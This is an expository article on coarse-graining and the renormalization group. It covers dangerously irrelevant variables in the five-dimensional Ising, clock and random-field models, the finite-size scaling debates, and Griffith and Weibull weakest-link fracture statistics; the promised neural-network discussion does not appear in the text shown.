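# Dangerously irrelevant variables, weakest-link failure and rare fluctuations, and their counterparts in trained neural networks

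## How coarse-graining works and what it discards

Physicists and engineers usually describe a large system by a few averaged quantities, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas or the stiffness of a metal bar, rather than by the positions of its atoms. In some well-understood systems, however, a detail that the averages leave out still decides what happens. The theory of when such detail matters comes mostly from materials engineering and statistical physics, the study of how the behaviour of large systems arises from their many small parts. The same question now arises for trained neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers and which engineers judge largely by average scores.

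An engineer can compute a steel bar's stiffness from averages, but not its breaking load. Steel consists of small crystals, or grains, that vary in stiffness. A bar with a cross-section of one square centimetre and grains 20 micrometres wide has about 250,000 grains side by side across it. If their stiffnesses scatter independently by 20 per cent, the average over the cross-section scatters by 20 per cent divided by the square root of 250,000, which is 0.04 per cent. Two such bars are equally stiff for any practical purpose, so a single average can replace the 250,000 separate stiffnesses.

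That replacement is a coarse-graining, which exchanges a detailed description for one with fewer variables, usually by averaging or summing over the detail. The observable is the quantity we want to predict, here the stiffness. An observable is self-averaging if its value in one large sample is almost certainly close to the average over samples. Stiffness is self-averaging because every grain contributes its share.

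Breaking load is different, because a brittle bar breaks where its worst crack starts to spread, and the average crack length is a poor guide to the longest. Kawamura, Hatano and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical Physics of Fracture, Friction and Earthquake*, make this distinction for brittle solids with random defects: all the connected paths through the material contribute to its elasticity, while the most dangerous defect alone determines its strength. (Tough steel stretches before it breaks, which blunts small cracks, so the contrast is weaker there than in glass or in steel cold enough to be brittle.) They also report an argument that strength probably becomes self-averaging again in a solid with so many defects that it barely holds together. If so, whether self-averaging holds depends on the observable and the regime, not just on the material.

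### The renormalization step

One round of averaging is enough to find the stiffness of the bar because distant grains hardly affect one another. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) gives the flow of water as the standard example of a system whose atomic fluctuations average out, leaving the classical equations of fluids. It contrasts this with the critical point of water, at a pressure of 218 atmospheres, where the difference between liquid and steam vanishes. There, drops and bubbles of every size coexist, from atomic dimensions up to visible ones, and the fluid turns milky because it scatters light strongly. No single block size separates detail from average in such a fluid, so Wilson's strategy was to average over one length scale at a time, starting with the smallest.

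A magnet is the usual example. In the Ising model, the simplest model of one, every site of a lattice carries a spin that is either +1 or −1, and two neighbouring spins have a lower energy if they agree. Heat works against agreement. A single number K, the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature, measures the balance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare break the renormalization group (RG) step into these operations:

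- Group the spins into blocks b sites wide and replace each block by its average.
- Shrink all lengths by the factor b, so that the blocks sit as close together as the old spins did.
- Multiply the new variables by a constant, so that they fluctuate as strongly as the old ones.

In 1966, the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that, near the critical point, blocks of 2×2×2 spins act like single spins at a different effective temperature and in a different effective magnetic field. Repeatedly grouping spins into blocks this way gives a sequence of effective temperatures, one for each scale.

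For a chain of spins in one dimension anyone can do the calculation. Instead of averaging, let every second spin represent its pair and sum over the spins in between. A spin that sits between two neighbours contributes 2 cosh 2K to the total weight if those neighbours agree, and 2 if they disagree. The ratio of the two weights is therefore cosh 2K. A direct coupling K′ between the two remaining spins would produce the ratio e^(2K′), so the new coupling satisfies

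e^(2K′) = cosh 2K.

Starting from K = 1, successive steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Spins sixteen sites apart are almost independent, although neighbours in the original chain are strongly correlated. This fits the fact that the Ising model has a phase transition only in more than one dimension (Berche, Ellis and colleagues, 2022, *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*).

In the chain, the step discards the values of the spins it sums over. One can calculate K = 1 back from K′ = 0.66, but not recover those values. The summed weights give the exact probabilities of the remaining spins, so the step loses nothing about observables that involve only those spins.

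In two or more dimensions, summing over some spins creates new couplings between distant ones, and the step can fail. van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, proved that at low temperature, for several common ways of forming blocks, no reasonable set of couplings produces the probabilities of the block spins, although those probabilities always exist. The step works at high temperature, but they could prove very little near the critical point, where physicists most want to use it. The picture of couplings that change smoothly with scale is accepted because it has given good results, but it is not a general theorem.

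### Fixed points and universality

A fixed point is a description that the RG step leaves unchanged. In the chain, K = 0 is a fixed point because independent spins stay independent at every scale, and infinite K, or perfect order, is another. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a general argument that a fixed point's correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to agree, must be zero or infinite. Each RG step divides this length by b, but a fixed point must keep it the same. A length of zero corresponds to complete disorder or complete order, and an infinite length to a critical point.

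As a magnet warms toward its critical temperature Tc, its magnetization falls to zero as (Tc − T) raised to a power, or critical exponent, of about 1/3. Liquids at their critical points and certain alloys have the same exponents as magnets, though their atoms have little in common. This agreement, called universality, had puzzled experimenters. In Wilson's explanation, the descriptions of these systems all approach the same critical fixed point as the scale grows, and so lose their dependence on atomic detail.

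To see which details drop out, consider a system whose description lies close to a fixed point, and let g measure its departure in some direction. One step multiplies g by a factor that depends only on b. Shrinking lengths by 2 and then by 3 must have the same effect as shrinking them by 6 at once, and only a power of b has this property. So

g becomes g · b^y,

with an exponent y that belongs to the direction. If y is positive the departure grows, and the variable is relevant. If y is negative the departure shrinks, and the variable is irrelevant. At y = 0 the variable is marginal, and one has to calculate more precisely to learn its fate. Take an irrelevant variable with y = −1 and a starting value of 0.5. Ten doublings of the length scale divide it by 1,024 and leave about 0.0005. A relevant variable with y = +1 that starts at 0.001 has by then reached about 1.

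In a magnet without an external field, temperature is the only relevant variable at the critical point, so an experimenter can reach the critical behaviour by adjusting the temperature alone, whatever the other couplings are. The exponent y for temperature is the reciprocal of the correlation-length exponent, which Wilson put at about 2/3 in three dimensions, so y is about 1.5. If a magnet is 0.1 per cent above its critical temperature, this departure of 0.001 grows to order 1 after between six and seven doublings of the length scale, and the spins are therefore correlated over about a hundred atomic spacings.

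### The central limit theorem as the simplest case

Probability theory has an RG that requires no lattice or energy. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random variables with the same distribution and finite variance approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) as the number of terms grows. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* treats the theorem as repeated coarse-graining. Each round adds two independent copies of a variable with mean zero and divides by √2 to keep the variance the same. The next round does this with two independent copies of the result. After m rounds, the result is the sum of n = 2^m original variables, divided by √n. The normal distribution is a fixed point of this procedure because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal.

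Cumulants, the quantities that add when independent variables add, determine how fast other distributions approach the Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. Adding two independent copies of a variable doubles the k-th cumulant, and dividing the sum by √2 divides that cumulant by 2^(k/2), so each round multiplies it by 2^(1−k/2). In the notation g · b^y, with b now the factor by which the number of terms grows instead of the length, y equals 1 − k/2.

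| Feature of the distribution | y | Factor per doubling | Factor at 1,024 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (k = 1) | +1/2 | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance (k = 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness (k = 3) | −1/2 | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| Excess kurtosis (k = 4) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

The mean grows, so one subtracts it at the start. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it falls as n^(−1/2). Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance, and it falls as 1/n. All cumulants from k = 3 upwards are irrelevant, and *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) identifies these terms as setting the speed of convergence and the corrections to the bell curve. *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (2026) extends the procedure from single sums to whole random paths, with Brownian motion as the fixed point, and recovers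 the same factors.

Two very different distributions illustrate this. The waiting time for a radioactive decay with a mean of 1 second has a standard deviation of 1 second, a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. A number drawn uniformly from the range −0.73 to 2.73 has the same mean and standard deviation, but a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −1.2. A single waiting time falls below its mean 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the uniform number. The sum of 1,024 waiting times has a skewness of only 0.06 and falls below its mean 50.4 per cent of the time, so it is hard to tell apart from the sum of 1,024 uniform numbers.

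Coarse-graining also involves choosing how to rescale. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) lets the divisor vary. Dividing by √2 keeps the variance the same at each doubling. Dividing by 2, which gives a plain average, halves the variance each time, so the distribution contracts to a spike at the mean. The stiffness of the steel bar is a plain average of this kind, so even its scatter is irrelevant, which is why it is self-averaging.

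### Irrelevant for what, and where

A variable is irrelevant only for a given observable, near a given fixed point and in a given limit, although "irrelevant" sounds like a property of the variable itself.

The details that matter change when the observable is the largest of 1,024 draws instead of their sum. For the waiting times from before, the largest draw averages about 7.5 seconds and varies by more than a second from one batch to the next. For the evenly spread numbers, it is about 2.73 every time. The shape of the upper tail, which had almost vanished from the sums, determines the maximum. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) applies nearly the same RG-like procedure to sums and maxima and derives separate families of universal laws for them. Maxima therefore have their own kind of universality, and a detail that is irrelevant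 for sums sorts distributions into different classes for maxima.

Whether a detail shrinks or grows under coarse-graining depends as much on the fixed point as on the detail itself. Jona-Lasinio studies a model in which spins form pairs, pairs form fours, and so on, and blocks whose spins agree have a lower energy. A number c between 1 and 2 sets how strongly large blocks couple. When c = 1.5 and individual spins follow a bell curve, the sum of n spins divided by √n keeps its bell shape at high temperature, but its variance is 1/(1 − 6β), where β is the inverse temperature. The variance is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 0.16. It diverges at β = 1/6, where sums of 1,024 spins fluctuate by about 135 instead of 32, so √n is no longer the right divisor. With the right divisor, a bell curve is again a fixed point. Near it, a fourth-order departure from the bell shape, the kind that excess kurtosis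 measures, shrinks by 11 per cent each time the block size doubles. If only the coupling between blocks changes, to c = 1.3, the same departure grows by 18 per cent per doubling until the distribution approaches a fixed point with a different shape.

A negative y guarantees only that a variable eventually becomes small. With y = −1/2, the number of terms must grow a hundredfold to reduce the skewness tenfold. The bell curve also describes only typical sums, and it can give badly wrong probabilities for sums far out in the tail, however many terms there are. Setting a shrinking variable to zero is safe only if the observable changes smoothly as the variable approaches zero, which physicists often assume without saying so.

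A discarded detail can still decide the outcome through four mechanisms. A dangerously irrelevant variable, which Berche and colleagues credit to the physicist Michael Fisher, shrinks to zero under the RG step but still determines the critical exponents. In a weakest-link system, one flaw determines the strength of the whole. A single rare fluctuation can start a phase change. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state spoils the forecast.

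## Dangerously irrelevant variables

We cannot set a dangerously irrelevant variable to zero, because the observable diverges or changes character as the variable vanishes.

Let t measure the distance from the critical temperature and let u be an irrelevant variable. Coarse-graining a magnet until the blocks are as wide as the correlation length brings t to about 1 or −1 and shrinks u to some small number z. An ordinary irrelevant variable affects the observable through a factor such as A + Bz, where A is neither zero nor infinite. If A and B are of similar size and z = 0.01, setting z to zero changes the result by about 1 per cent. A dangerous variable enters through a negative power, z^(−κ) with κ positive. If κ = 1/2, this factor is 10 at z = 0.01 and 100 at z = 0.0001.

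As the magnet approaches its critical point, its correlation length grows and z shrinks. The extra factor is therefore a power of t, and it changes the critical exponent.

Berche and colleagues trace the concept to a lecture course that Fisher gave at Stellenbosch in 1982 and published the next year. They suspect that he had the idea much earlier, since physicists often cite a lecture of his from 1973. Amit and Peliti also published *On dangerous irrelevant operators* in 1982. Fisher wanted to explain why the RG seemed to give wrong exponents for magnets in more than four dimensions. He traced the error to a tacit assumption that certain functions stay finite and non-zero when an irrelevant variable vanishes, and found nothing wrong with the RG itself. He thought the phenomenon "although not common, is not truly exceptional".

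### The Ising model above four dimensions

Above four dimensions a magnet is simple enough for a theory that ignores fluctuations to give the right exponents. Landau's theory describes the magnet by its average magnetization m and by a free energy per unit volume, the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimizes:

f = t m²/2 + u m⁴/4!

Below the transition, t is negative, so the first term favours a large m. Because u is positive, the second term keeps m finite.

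Landau's theory is reliable if the fluctuations of the magnetization within a correlated region are small compared with the magnetization itself. Berche and colleagues compare the two using Landau's exponents. The ratio of fluctuations to squared magnetization varies as t^(d/2 − 2) in d dimensions, so it vanishes at the critical point if d is greater than 4. In five dimensions, for example, it varies as the square root of t. Physicists call 4 the upper critical dimension of the Ising model.

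The minimum of f follows from setting its derivative, t m + u m³/6, to zero:

m² = −6t/u, and f = −3t²/(2u).

Take t = −0.01. With u = 1 the magnetization is 0.24, with u = 0.01 it is 2.4, and with u = 0.0001 it is 24. At u = 0 there is no answer at all, because f then falls for ever as m grows. (A real magnet cannot exceed full alignment, but Landau's formula holds only for small m and has no such ceiling.)

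u is nevertheless irrelevant under the RG. The full free energy also contains half the square of the gradient of m, which penalizes variation of m from place to place. If we shrink all lengths by a factor b, this term keeps its coefficient only if we also multiply m by b^(d/2 − 1). Then t becomes b² t, and u becomes b^(4−d) u. In five dimensions u therefore has y = −1 and halves each time the length scale doubles.

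A common factor accounts for the rescaling of m, and in five dimensions this gives

m(t, u) = b^(−3/2) · m(b² t, u/b).

Now coarse-grain up to the correlation length by choosing b = |t|^(−1/2):

m(t, u) = |t|^(3/4) · m(−1, u |t|^(1/2)).

Near the critical point the second argument, z = u |t|^(1/2), is tiny, but it can't be set to zero because Landau's formula gives m(−1, z) = √(6/z), which diverges as z approaches 0. This factor contributes |t|^(−1/4), so the magnetization vanishes as |t|^(1/2), and κ is 1/2 here. Ignoring the factor would give |t|^(3/4) instead. At |t| = 0.0001, |t|^(1/2) is 0.01 and |t|^(3/4) is 0.001, and the ratio between them grows as |t| shrinks.

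The same calculation for other observables in five dimensions shows where u causes problems. The susceptibility is the magnetization that a weak magnetic field produces, divided by the field's strength.

| Observable | Dependence on u | Power with u set to zero | Correct power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetization below the transition, against t | u^(−1/2) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Magnetization at the transition, against the field | u^(−1/3) | 3/7 | 1/3 |
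| Free energy below the transition, against t | u^(−1) | 5/2 | 2 |
| Susceptibility, against t | none | −1 | −1 |
| Correlation length, against t | none | −1/2 | −1/2 |

So u is dangerous for the first three observables and harmless for the last two. In four dimensions the wrong and right powers agree, apart from logarithms, and the mismatch grows as the dimension increases above four.

The free energy also violates hyperscaling, a law that holds in two and three dimensions. There, each correlated region contributes roughly one unit of thermal energy (the temperature times Boltzmann's constant) to the part of the free energy that is singular at the transition. This part, per unit volume, therefore varies as one over the volume of a correlated region, or |t|^(dν), where ν is the exponent of the correlation length. Physicists write the same power of t as 2 − α, where α is the exponent of the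 specific heat, so hyperscaling states that dν = 2 − α. In five dimensions, dν is 2.5 but 2 − α is 2. Landau's formula shows why. With u = 1 and |t| = 0.0001, a correlated region contains 10 billion sites and carries a free energy of about 150 thermal units instead of one, and this number diverges as t goes to zero.

Fisher's repair restores the exponents, but it relies on the RG step, whose validity near critical points is generally uncertain. van Enter and colleagues report indications, but no proof, that for Ising models in four or more dimensions the step may fail to produce a sensible set of couplings in the critical region. Mathematicians have derived Landau's exponents by other methods, so the exponents hold whether or not the step fails.

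The upper critical dimension is not always 4, so some systems lie above it without having five dimensions. Berche and colleagues put it at 3 for tricritical points, where a line of abrupt phase transitions ends, and at 6 for percolation, the formation of a connected path through randomly placed links. It also falls as the range of the forces grows. If the coupling in d dimensions decays with distance r as 1/r^(d+σ), with σ no greater than 2, the upper critical dimension is 2σ. With σ = 0.2, even a one-dimensional chain lies above it, and simulations of such chains and of two-dimensional lattices agree with the theory. Kenna and Berche (2014), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, point out that long-range models of this type are within reach of experiments.

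### Finite lattices and a dispute over hyperscaling

In a finite simulated lattice, the susceptibility has a rounded peak instead of diverging. The peak lies at the pseudocritical temperature, slightly away from the true critical temperature. The usual rule for predicting its height is to replace the correlation length with the width of the lattice, L. Above four dimensions the susceptibility varies as the square of the correlation length, so the rule predicts a height proportional to L². In 1985, however, the physicist Kurt Binder found that the height grew as L^(5/2) in simulations of the five-dimensional Ising model. His lattices had periodic boundaries, so each face joined the opposite one and no spin sat on a surface.

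The variable u explains the number. At the critical temperature t is zero, so a uniform magnetization m adds only L⁵ u m⁴/4! to the lattice's energy. Thermal agitation increases m until this added energy is about one thermal unit, so m is of order u^(−1/4) L^(−5/4). The susceptibility is the number of spins times the average of m², or about u^(−1/2) L^(5/2). If u were zero, a uniform magnetization would add no energy and its fluctuations would be unlimited.

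Physicists agreed on the L^(5/2) scaling but disagreed about what it implied for the correlation length. In 1985, Binder, Nauenberg, Privman and Young had extended Fisher's idea to finite systems. They assumed that the correlation length could not exceed the size of the lattice, and Binder introduced a second, "thermodynamic" length to account for the susceptibility. In this traditional view, hyperscaling fails above four dimensions, and the behavior of a finite lattice depends on its boundary conditions.

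Berche, Kenna and Walter (2012), in *Hyperscaling above the upper critical dimension*, dropped that assumption. Édouard Brézin had calculated in 1982 that the correlation length of a periodic lattice grows as L^(d/4), and their own simulations and earlier ones confirmed L^(5/4) in five dimensions. A lattice 16 sites wide would then have a correlation length of order 32. This sounds impossible, but Berche and colleagues argue that a correlation length is the distance scale of an exponential decay, not the size of an object, so it need not fit inside the lattice. They call the exponent d/4 koppa, after an archaic Greek letter that Fisher himself suggested, and rewrite hyperscaling as

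dν/koppa = 2 − α.

In five dimensions the left side is 2.5/1.25 = 2, as it should be.

For an infinite Ising magnet, this repair partly restates the old law with d held at 4, since setting koppa to d/4 turns the new law into 4ν = 2 − α. Its testable predictions are about finite lattices, and the evidence for them is strong when the boundaries are periodic. The random-field Ising model, described below, provides another test because its upper critical dimension is 6 instead of 4. *Finite-size scaling of the random-field Ising model above the upper critical dimension* (2023) simulated this model in seven dimensions with periodic boundaries and found that the finite-size laws hold if L is replaced by L^(7/6).

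#### Free boundaries

With free boundaries, the spins on a face have no neighbours beyond it. Early simulations of the five-dimensional model with free boundaries gave the traditional L² scaling at the critical temperature. Berche, Kenna and Walter objected that these lattices were too small to count as five-dimensional. The largest was 24 sites wide, and 35 per cent of its sites lay on the surface. They simulated lattices up to 40 sites wide and left the outer quarter on each side out of their averages. At the pseudocritical temperature, the remaining core followed L^(5/2), as it does with periodic boundaries. At the critical temperature, their fits gave L^1.92 for the core and L^1.71 for the whole lattice, matching neither L² nor L^(5/2).

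Larger lattices settled the second point. In *Finite size scaling of the 5D Ising model with free boundary conditions*, Lundow and Markström (2014) simulated lattices up to a width of L = 160. The largest had more than 100 billion spins, with only 6 per cent of them on the surface. At the critical temperature the susceptibility followed 0.0827 L² + 0.817 L. They also fitted the susceptibility divided by L^(5/2) without fixing any exponents in advance. If the rival theory were right, this ratio would level off at a positive value, but the fitted limit was 0.0000 ± 0.0004, and the ratio fell as L^(−0.51).

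For a lattice of width 160 with free boundaries, Lundow and Markström's formula gives a susceptibility of about 2,250. Their estimate for periodic boundaries, 1.742 L^(5/2), gives about 564,000, or 250 times as much, at the same temperature and with the same interior couplings. Enlarging the lattice does not remove the difference. The fraction of sites on the surface falls towards zero, but they note that at every size half of all sites lie within 6.5 per cent of the lattice's width from the boundary.

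The reason is the energy of the broadest possible fluctuation. In a periodic lattice a uniform magnetization has no gradient, so only u limits it. With free boundaries the magnetization has to fall off towards the faces, which takes a gradient energy of order L⁵ · m²/L². Setting that to one thermal unit gives m of order L^(−3/2) and a susceptibility of order L². The u term is then about L⁵ m⁴, or 1/L, which vanishes in large lattices, so u is harmless with free boundaries though it is dangerous with periodic ones. The magnetization that Lundow and Markström measured with free boundaries did fall as L^(−3/2), compared with L^(−5/4) for periodic boundaries. Its distribution was also Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3.000, compared with 2.188 for a periodic lattice.

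In their 2022 lecture notes, Berche and colleagues accept the L² scaling at the critical temperature and attribute it to the shift of the peak. With free boundaries, the pseudocritical temperature lies below the critical temperature by an amount of order L^(−2), but the peak's width is only of order L^(−5/2). For L = 100, these are 0.0001 and 0.00001, up to constant factors. At the critical temperature, the lattice is therefore well outside its peak and still disordered, so its magnetization is too small for u to matter.

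The free lattice's behavior at its own peak is less certain. Berche and colleagues described a consensus that it follows the periodic laws there. But Lundow and Markström (2016), in *The scaling window of the 5D Ising model with free boundary conditions*, reported that the susceptibility follows L² throughout a temperature window whose width is of order 1/L², the same order as the shift of the peak. *When correlations exceed system size* (2023) found in simulations that the magnetization follows the periodic law at the peak, but only after leaving out the smallest lattices. The susceptibility still followed L² there, which the paper attributes to the lattices being too small. *Universal finite-size scaling in high-dimensional critical phenomena* (2024) conjectures that free lattices obey the periodic laws in a window around the shifted peak, which would fit both Berche's view of the peak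 and the traditional view of the critical temperature.

In an infinite five-dimensional magnet at its critical point, the correlation between two spins falls as the inverse cube of the distance between them. In a periodic lattice of side L, it should level off at a plateau of order L^(−5/2). Summed over the L⁵ sites, the plateau gives the L^(5/2) in the susceptibility. Mathematicians have proved part of this for the Ising model at the critical temperature in more than four dimensions. According to *Boundary conditions and universal finite-size scaling* (2023), they have proved that there is no plateau with free boundaries. With periodic boundaries, they have proved a lower bound but no matching upper bound.

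Boundaries between periodic and free can give intermediate scaling. A periodic lattice in five dimensions has 5L⁴ couplings that join opposite faces, and *Boundary effects on finite-size scaling for the 5-dimensional Ising model* (2021) studies the effect of deleting them. Removing a number of order L² leaves the periodic law intact, as far as one can tell from the simulations. Removing a number of order L³ gives about L^2.275. Berche and colleagues also cite the finding that removing the L⁴ couplings along a single direction is enough to produce L².

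Two results remain unexplained. Lundow and Markström found that the specific heat of lattices with free boundaries approaches its limit as L^(−1/3), which neither side's theory predicts. Berche and colleagues concede that percolation with free boundaries seems to follow a different rule from the Ising model.

### Clock models and the direction of order

The dangerous variable changes the exponents in the five-dimensional magnet, whereas in a clock model it determines which way the magnet points. Each spin in a clock model is an arrow in a plane, and a small extra energy h, the anisotropy, favours q evenly spaced directions, like the hours on a clock face. Without the anisotropy, all directions are equivalent and the model is the XY model.

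In three dimensions with q of 4 or more, h is irrelevant at the critical point. The clock model therefore has the same critical exponents as the XY model, and near the transition its arrows show almost no preference for the q directions. But in the ordered phase, a large enough sample always settles into one of those directions, whereas at h = 0 it could settle into any direction. As h goes to zero, the size of the magnetization has a smooth limit, but its direction does not.

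A scaling argument shows how large the sample must be. Let ξ be the correlation length in atomic spacings. Up to the scale ξ, the anisotropy shrinks by a factor ξ^(−|y|). On larger scales the arrows have a fixed average length, and only their direction can vary. The energy per volume of a gradual twist falls as the square of the distance over which the arrows turn, while the anisotropy energy per volume stays the same, so the anisotropy gains on the twist as (L/ξ)². The two become equal at a second length ξ′, at which (ξ′/ξ)² = ξ^|y|, or

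ξ′ = ξ^(1 + |y|/2).

Numerical estimates of y are about −0.11 for four directions, −1.3 for five and −2.5 for six. Leaving out constant factors, a correlation length of 100 spacings gives:

| Preferred directions q | y of the anisotropy | Second length ξ′ (spacings) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.11 | 130 |
| 5 | −1.3 | 2,000 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 32,000 |

A six-direction magnet 1,000 spacings wide would thus appear to have no preferred direction, although it is ten times wider than its correlation length. Shao, Guo and Sandvik (2020), in *Monte Carlo Renormalization Flows in the Space of Relevant and Irrelevant Operators*, simulated three-dimensional clock models with four, five and six directions. A single scaling function described the whole course from the critical point to the locked state, but it needed two arguments, one for each length.

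The clock anisotropy shrinks near the critical fixed point and then grows in the ordered phase. Some field theorists use "dangerously irrelevant" for any variable that is irrelevant at short distances and becomes relevant at long ones, whether or not an observable diverges. The clock anisotropy fits both this usage and Fisher's, but u in the five-dimensional magnet fits only Fisher's.

### Temperature in the random-field Ising model

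In the random-field Ising model, each spin is subject to a magnetic field of random sign and strength, which often conflicts with the influence of its neighbours. In three dimensions the model has a phase transition even at zero temperature. Spins mostly align with their neighbours if the random fields are weak and with their own fields if they are strong. The fixed point that governs the transition is also at zero temperature. Temperature is irrelevant there, and T shrinks as b^(−θ) under the RG step. Numerical work on the three-dimensional model puts θ at about 1.5.

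We might therefore expect a cold sample and a warm one to behave alike near the transition, and in their static critical exponents they do. However, the temperature is dangerous for two other things. One is hyperscaling. The energy at stake in a correlated region is no longer about one thermal unit but grows as ξ^θ, so the law becomes

(d − θ)ν = 2 − α.

With ν at about 1.4, the left side is 2.1 and α is about −0.1. The ordinary law would give 4.2 and an α of −2.2, so ignoring θ would badly mispredict the specific heat.

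The other is the time the magnet needs to reach equilibrium. Thermal agitation has to lift a correlated region over an energy barrier to reverse it. The barrier grows as ξ^θ, and the waiting time is roughly the exponential of the barrier divided by the temperature. If the barrier is 10 thermal units at some distance from the transition, doubling the correlation length raises it to 28 units and makes the wait about 90 million times longer. In an ordinary magnet, where the relaxation time grows roughly as the square of the correlation length, the wait would be about four times longer. At zero temperature the wait is infinite, since nothing can lift the region over the barrier. An analyst who dropped T because it shrinks would get the static exponents right but miss that the sample may never reach equilibrium.

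### Irrelevant terms that permit a forbidden event

An irrelevant variable can also matter without being dangerous, if it breaks a symmetry that would otherwise forbid some event. One example is the hypothetical decay of the proton. Particle physicists expect the known theory of particles to be a coarse-grained description of something more detailed at much higher energies. The relevant and marginal terms of that description all conserve baryon number, and this conservation keeps the proton from decaying into lighter particles. The least irrelevant terms that let a proton decay have y = −2 and a coefficient 1/M², where M is the energy at which the unknown physics sets in.

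If such a term exists, the decay rate varies as the square of its coefficient, or 1/M⁴, so a tenfold increase in M makes the proton live 10,000 times longer. Experiments have already ruled out lifetimes below about 10³⁴ years for the most-sought decay. An ordinary irrelevant variable adds a small correction to an effect that exists without it. In this description, however, the decay rate is exactly zero without the term, so the term accounts for the entire rate.

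Nevertheless, the rate goes smoothly to zero with the coefficient, and no other prediction of the theory changes. The clock anisotropy also breaks a symmetry, but however weak it is, a large enough sample in the ordered phase locks fully into one of the q directions. A weaker anisotropy requires a larger sample but does not weaken the locking.

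## Weakest-link failure and the statistics of strength

The irrelevant variables of the magnets describe the whole system. A weakest-link system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, so its strength depends on a detail in one place, and a larger system is more likely to contain such a detail. Brittle fracture is the usual example. Its theory has to relate the size of a flaw to the stress at which it spreads, and then estimate how severe the worst flaw in a piece of material is likely to be.

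### Griffith's energy argument

According to elastic theory, the stress at the bottom of a scratch is several times the average stress, and this multiple depends on the scratch's shape but not its size. A scratch a ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore weaken a one-inch shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper, but in tests, smaller scratches did less harm. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, A. A. Griffith (1920) checked the stress calculation by scratching a soft iron wire in a spiral and measuring how it twisted under load. The calculation was right, so he rejected the usual rule that a solid breaks wherever the stress exceeds a fixed value.

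He replaced it with a balance of energies. Take a plate of unit thickness under a tensile stress σ, with a crack of length 2a at right angles to the pull. The crack lets the material around it relax, which releases an elastic energy of πσ²a²/E, where E is Young's modulus, the measure of stiffness. Creating the two faces of the crack costs 4aγ, where γ is the energy per unit area of new surface. The release grows as the square of the crack's length and the cost only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain length growth releases more energy than it costs. The two rates are equal when 2πσ²a/E = 4γ, and the failure stress is

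σ = √(2Eγ/(πa)).

For glass, with E = 70 GPa and γ = 1 J/m², a flaw with a = 1 micrometre spreads at a stress of about 210 MPa, and one with a = 100 micrometres spreads at about 21 MPa.

Griffith cracked glass bulbs and tubes, annealed them and burst them by internal pressure. In the bulbs, the bursting stress fell from 864 to 366 pounds per square inch as the crack length rose from 0.15 to 0.89 inch. The formula predicts that the stress multiplied by √a is the same for every crack, and in his ten tests this product stayed between 228 and 251, with a mean of 239. He had predicted 266, but his formula divided by Poisson's ratio, a measure of how much a stretched solid narrows, and the modern formula does not. Without that factor, the predicted value is only 133. The tests therefore support the dependence on crack length much better than the constant. With the modern formula, they imply that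 creating new surface took about 1.7 J/m², three times the surface tension he had extrapolated from hot glass.

Glass rods without any deliberate crack broke at 24,900 pounds per square inch (172 MPa). Griffith inferred that they contained flaws at least 5 micrometres long, about ten thousand times the distance between molecules. Thin fibres have less room for large flaws, and he found that strength rose from 172 MPa at a diameter of 1 millimetre to about 3,400 MPa at 3 micrometres. Strength also depended on a fibre's age. For a few seconds after he drew them, fibres up to half a millimetre thick withstood between 1,500 and 6,200 MPa whatever their diameter, and then weakened over some hours.

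### Weibull's law

Griffith's formula gives the strength of a part whose worst flaw is known. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, who published his theory of strength in 1939, needed only the probability that a small piece of the material fails. In *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (1951), he derived his distribution by considering a chain. If each link fails at a given load with probability P, a chain of n links survives with probability (1 − P)ⁿ, because every link has to survive. Writing 1 − P as e^(−φ) turns this into e^(−nφ).

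A solid of volume V corresponds to a chain of V/V₀ links, where V₀ is a reference volume. The function φ must rise with the stress s, starting from zero. Weibull chose the simplest such function, a power, and in its common form the law is

F = 1 − exp[−(V/V₀)(s/s₀)^m],

where F is the probability of failure, s₀ is the stress at which 63 per cent of the reference volumes fail, and m is the Weibull modulus. Stress and volume enter only through the product V·s^m. To keep F the same, a larger part must therefore carry a stress lower in proportion to V^(−1/m). The same exponent fixes the scatter between identical parts and the stress that an engineer can allow if failures must be rare:

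| Modulus m | Scatter of strength (standard deviation over mean) | Strength of a part 1,000 times larger | Stress at which one part in a million fails, relative to the median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.79 | 0.64 |

*Fracture strength* (Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues, 2014) cites typical moduli above 30 for metals, 5 to 20 for ceramics, and 2 to 4 for nacre, the lining of shells. The modulus of glass depends on how worn its surface is. The American design standard for window glass, ASTM E1300, assumes m = 7 and uses area in place of volume, because the flaws in a pane are on its surface.

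When stress is not uniform, as is usual, one integrates (s/s₀)^m over the volume. In a bar under pure bending, only the material near one face is under the full tension. With m = 10, the bar behaves like a uniformly stretched bar with 1/22 of its volume, so it appears 36 per cent stronger in bending than in tension. A reported strength is therefore incomplete without the specimen size and the type of test.

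According to *Is Wood a Material?*, craftsmen knew about the size effect for centuries, having seen that short ropes are stronger than long ones, although Galileo and Thomas Young had reasoned that the opposite was true.

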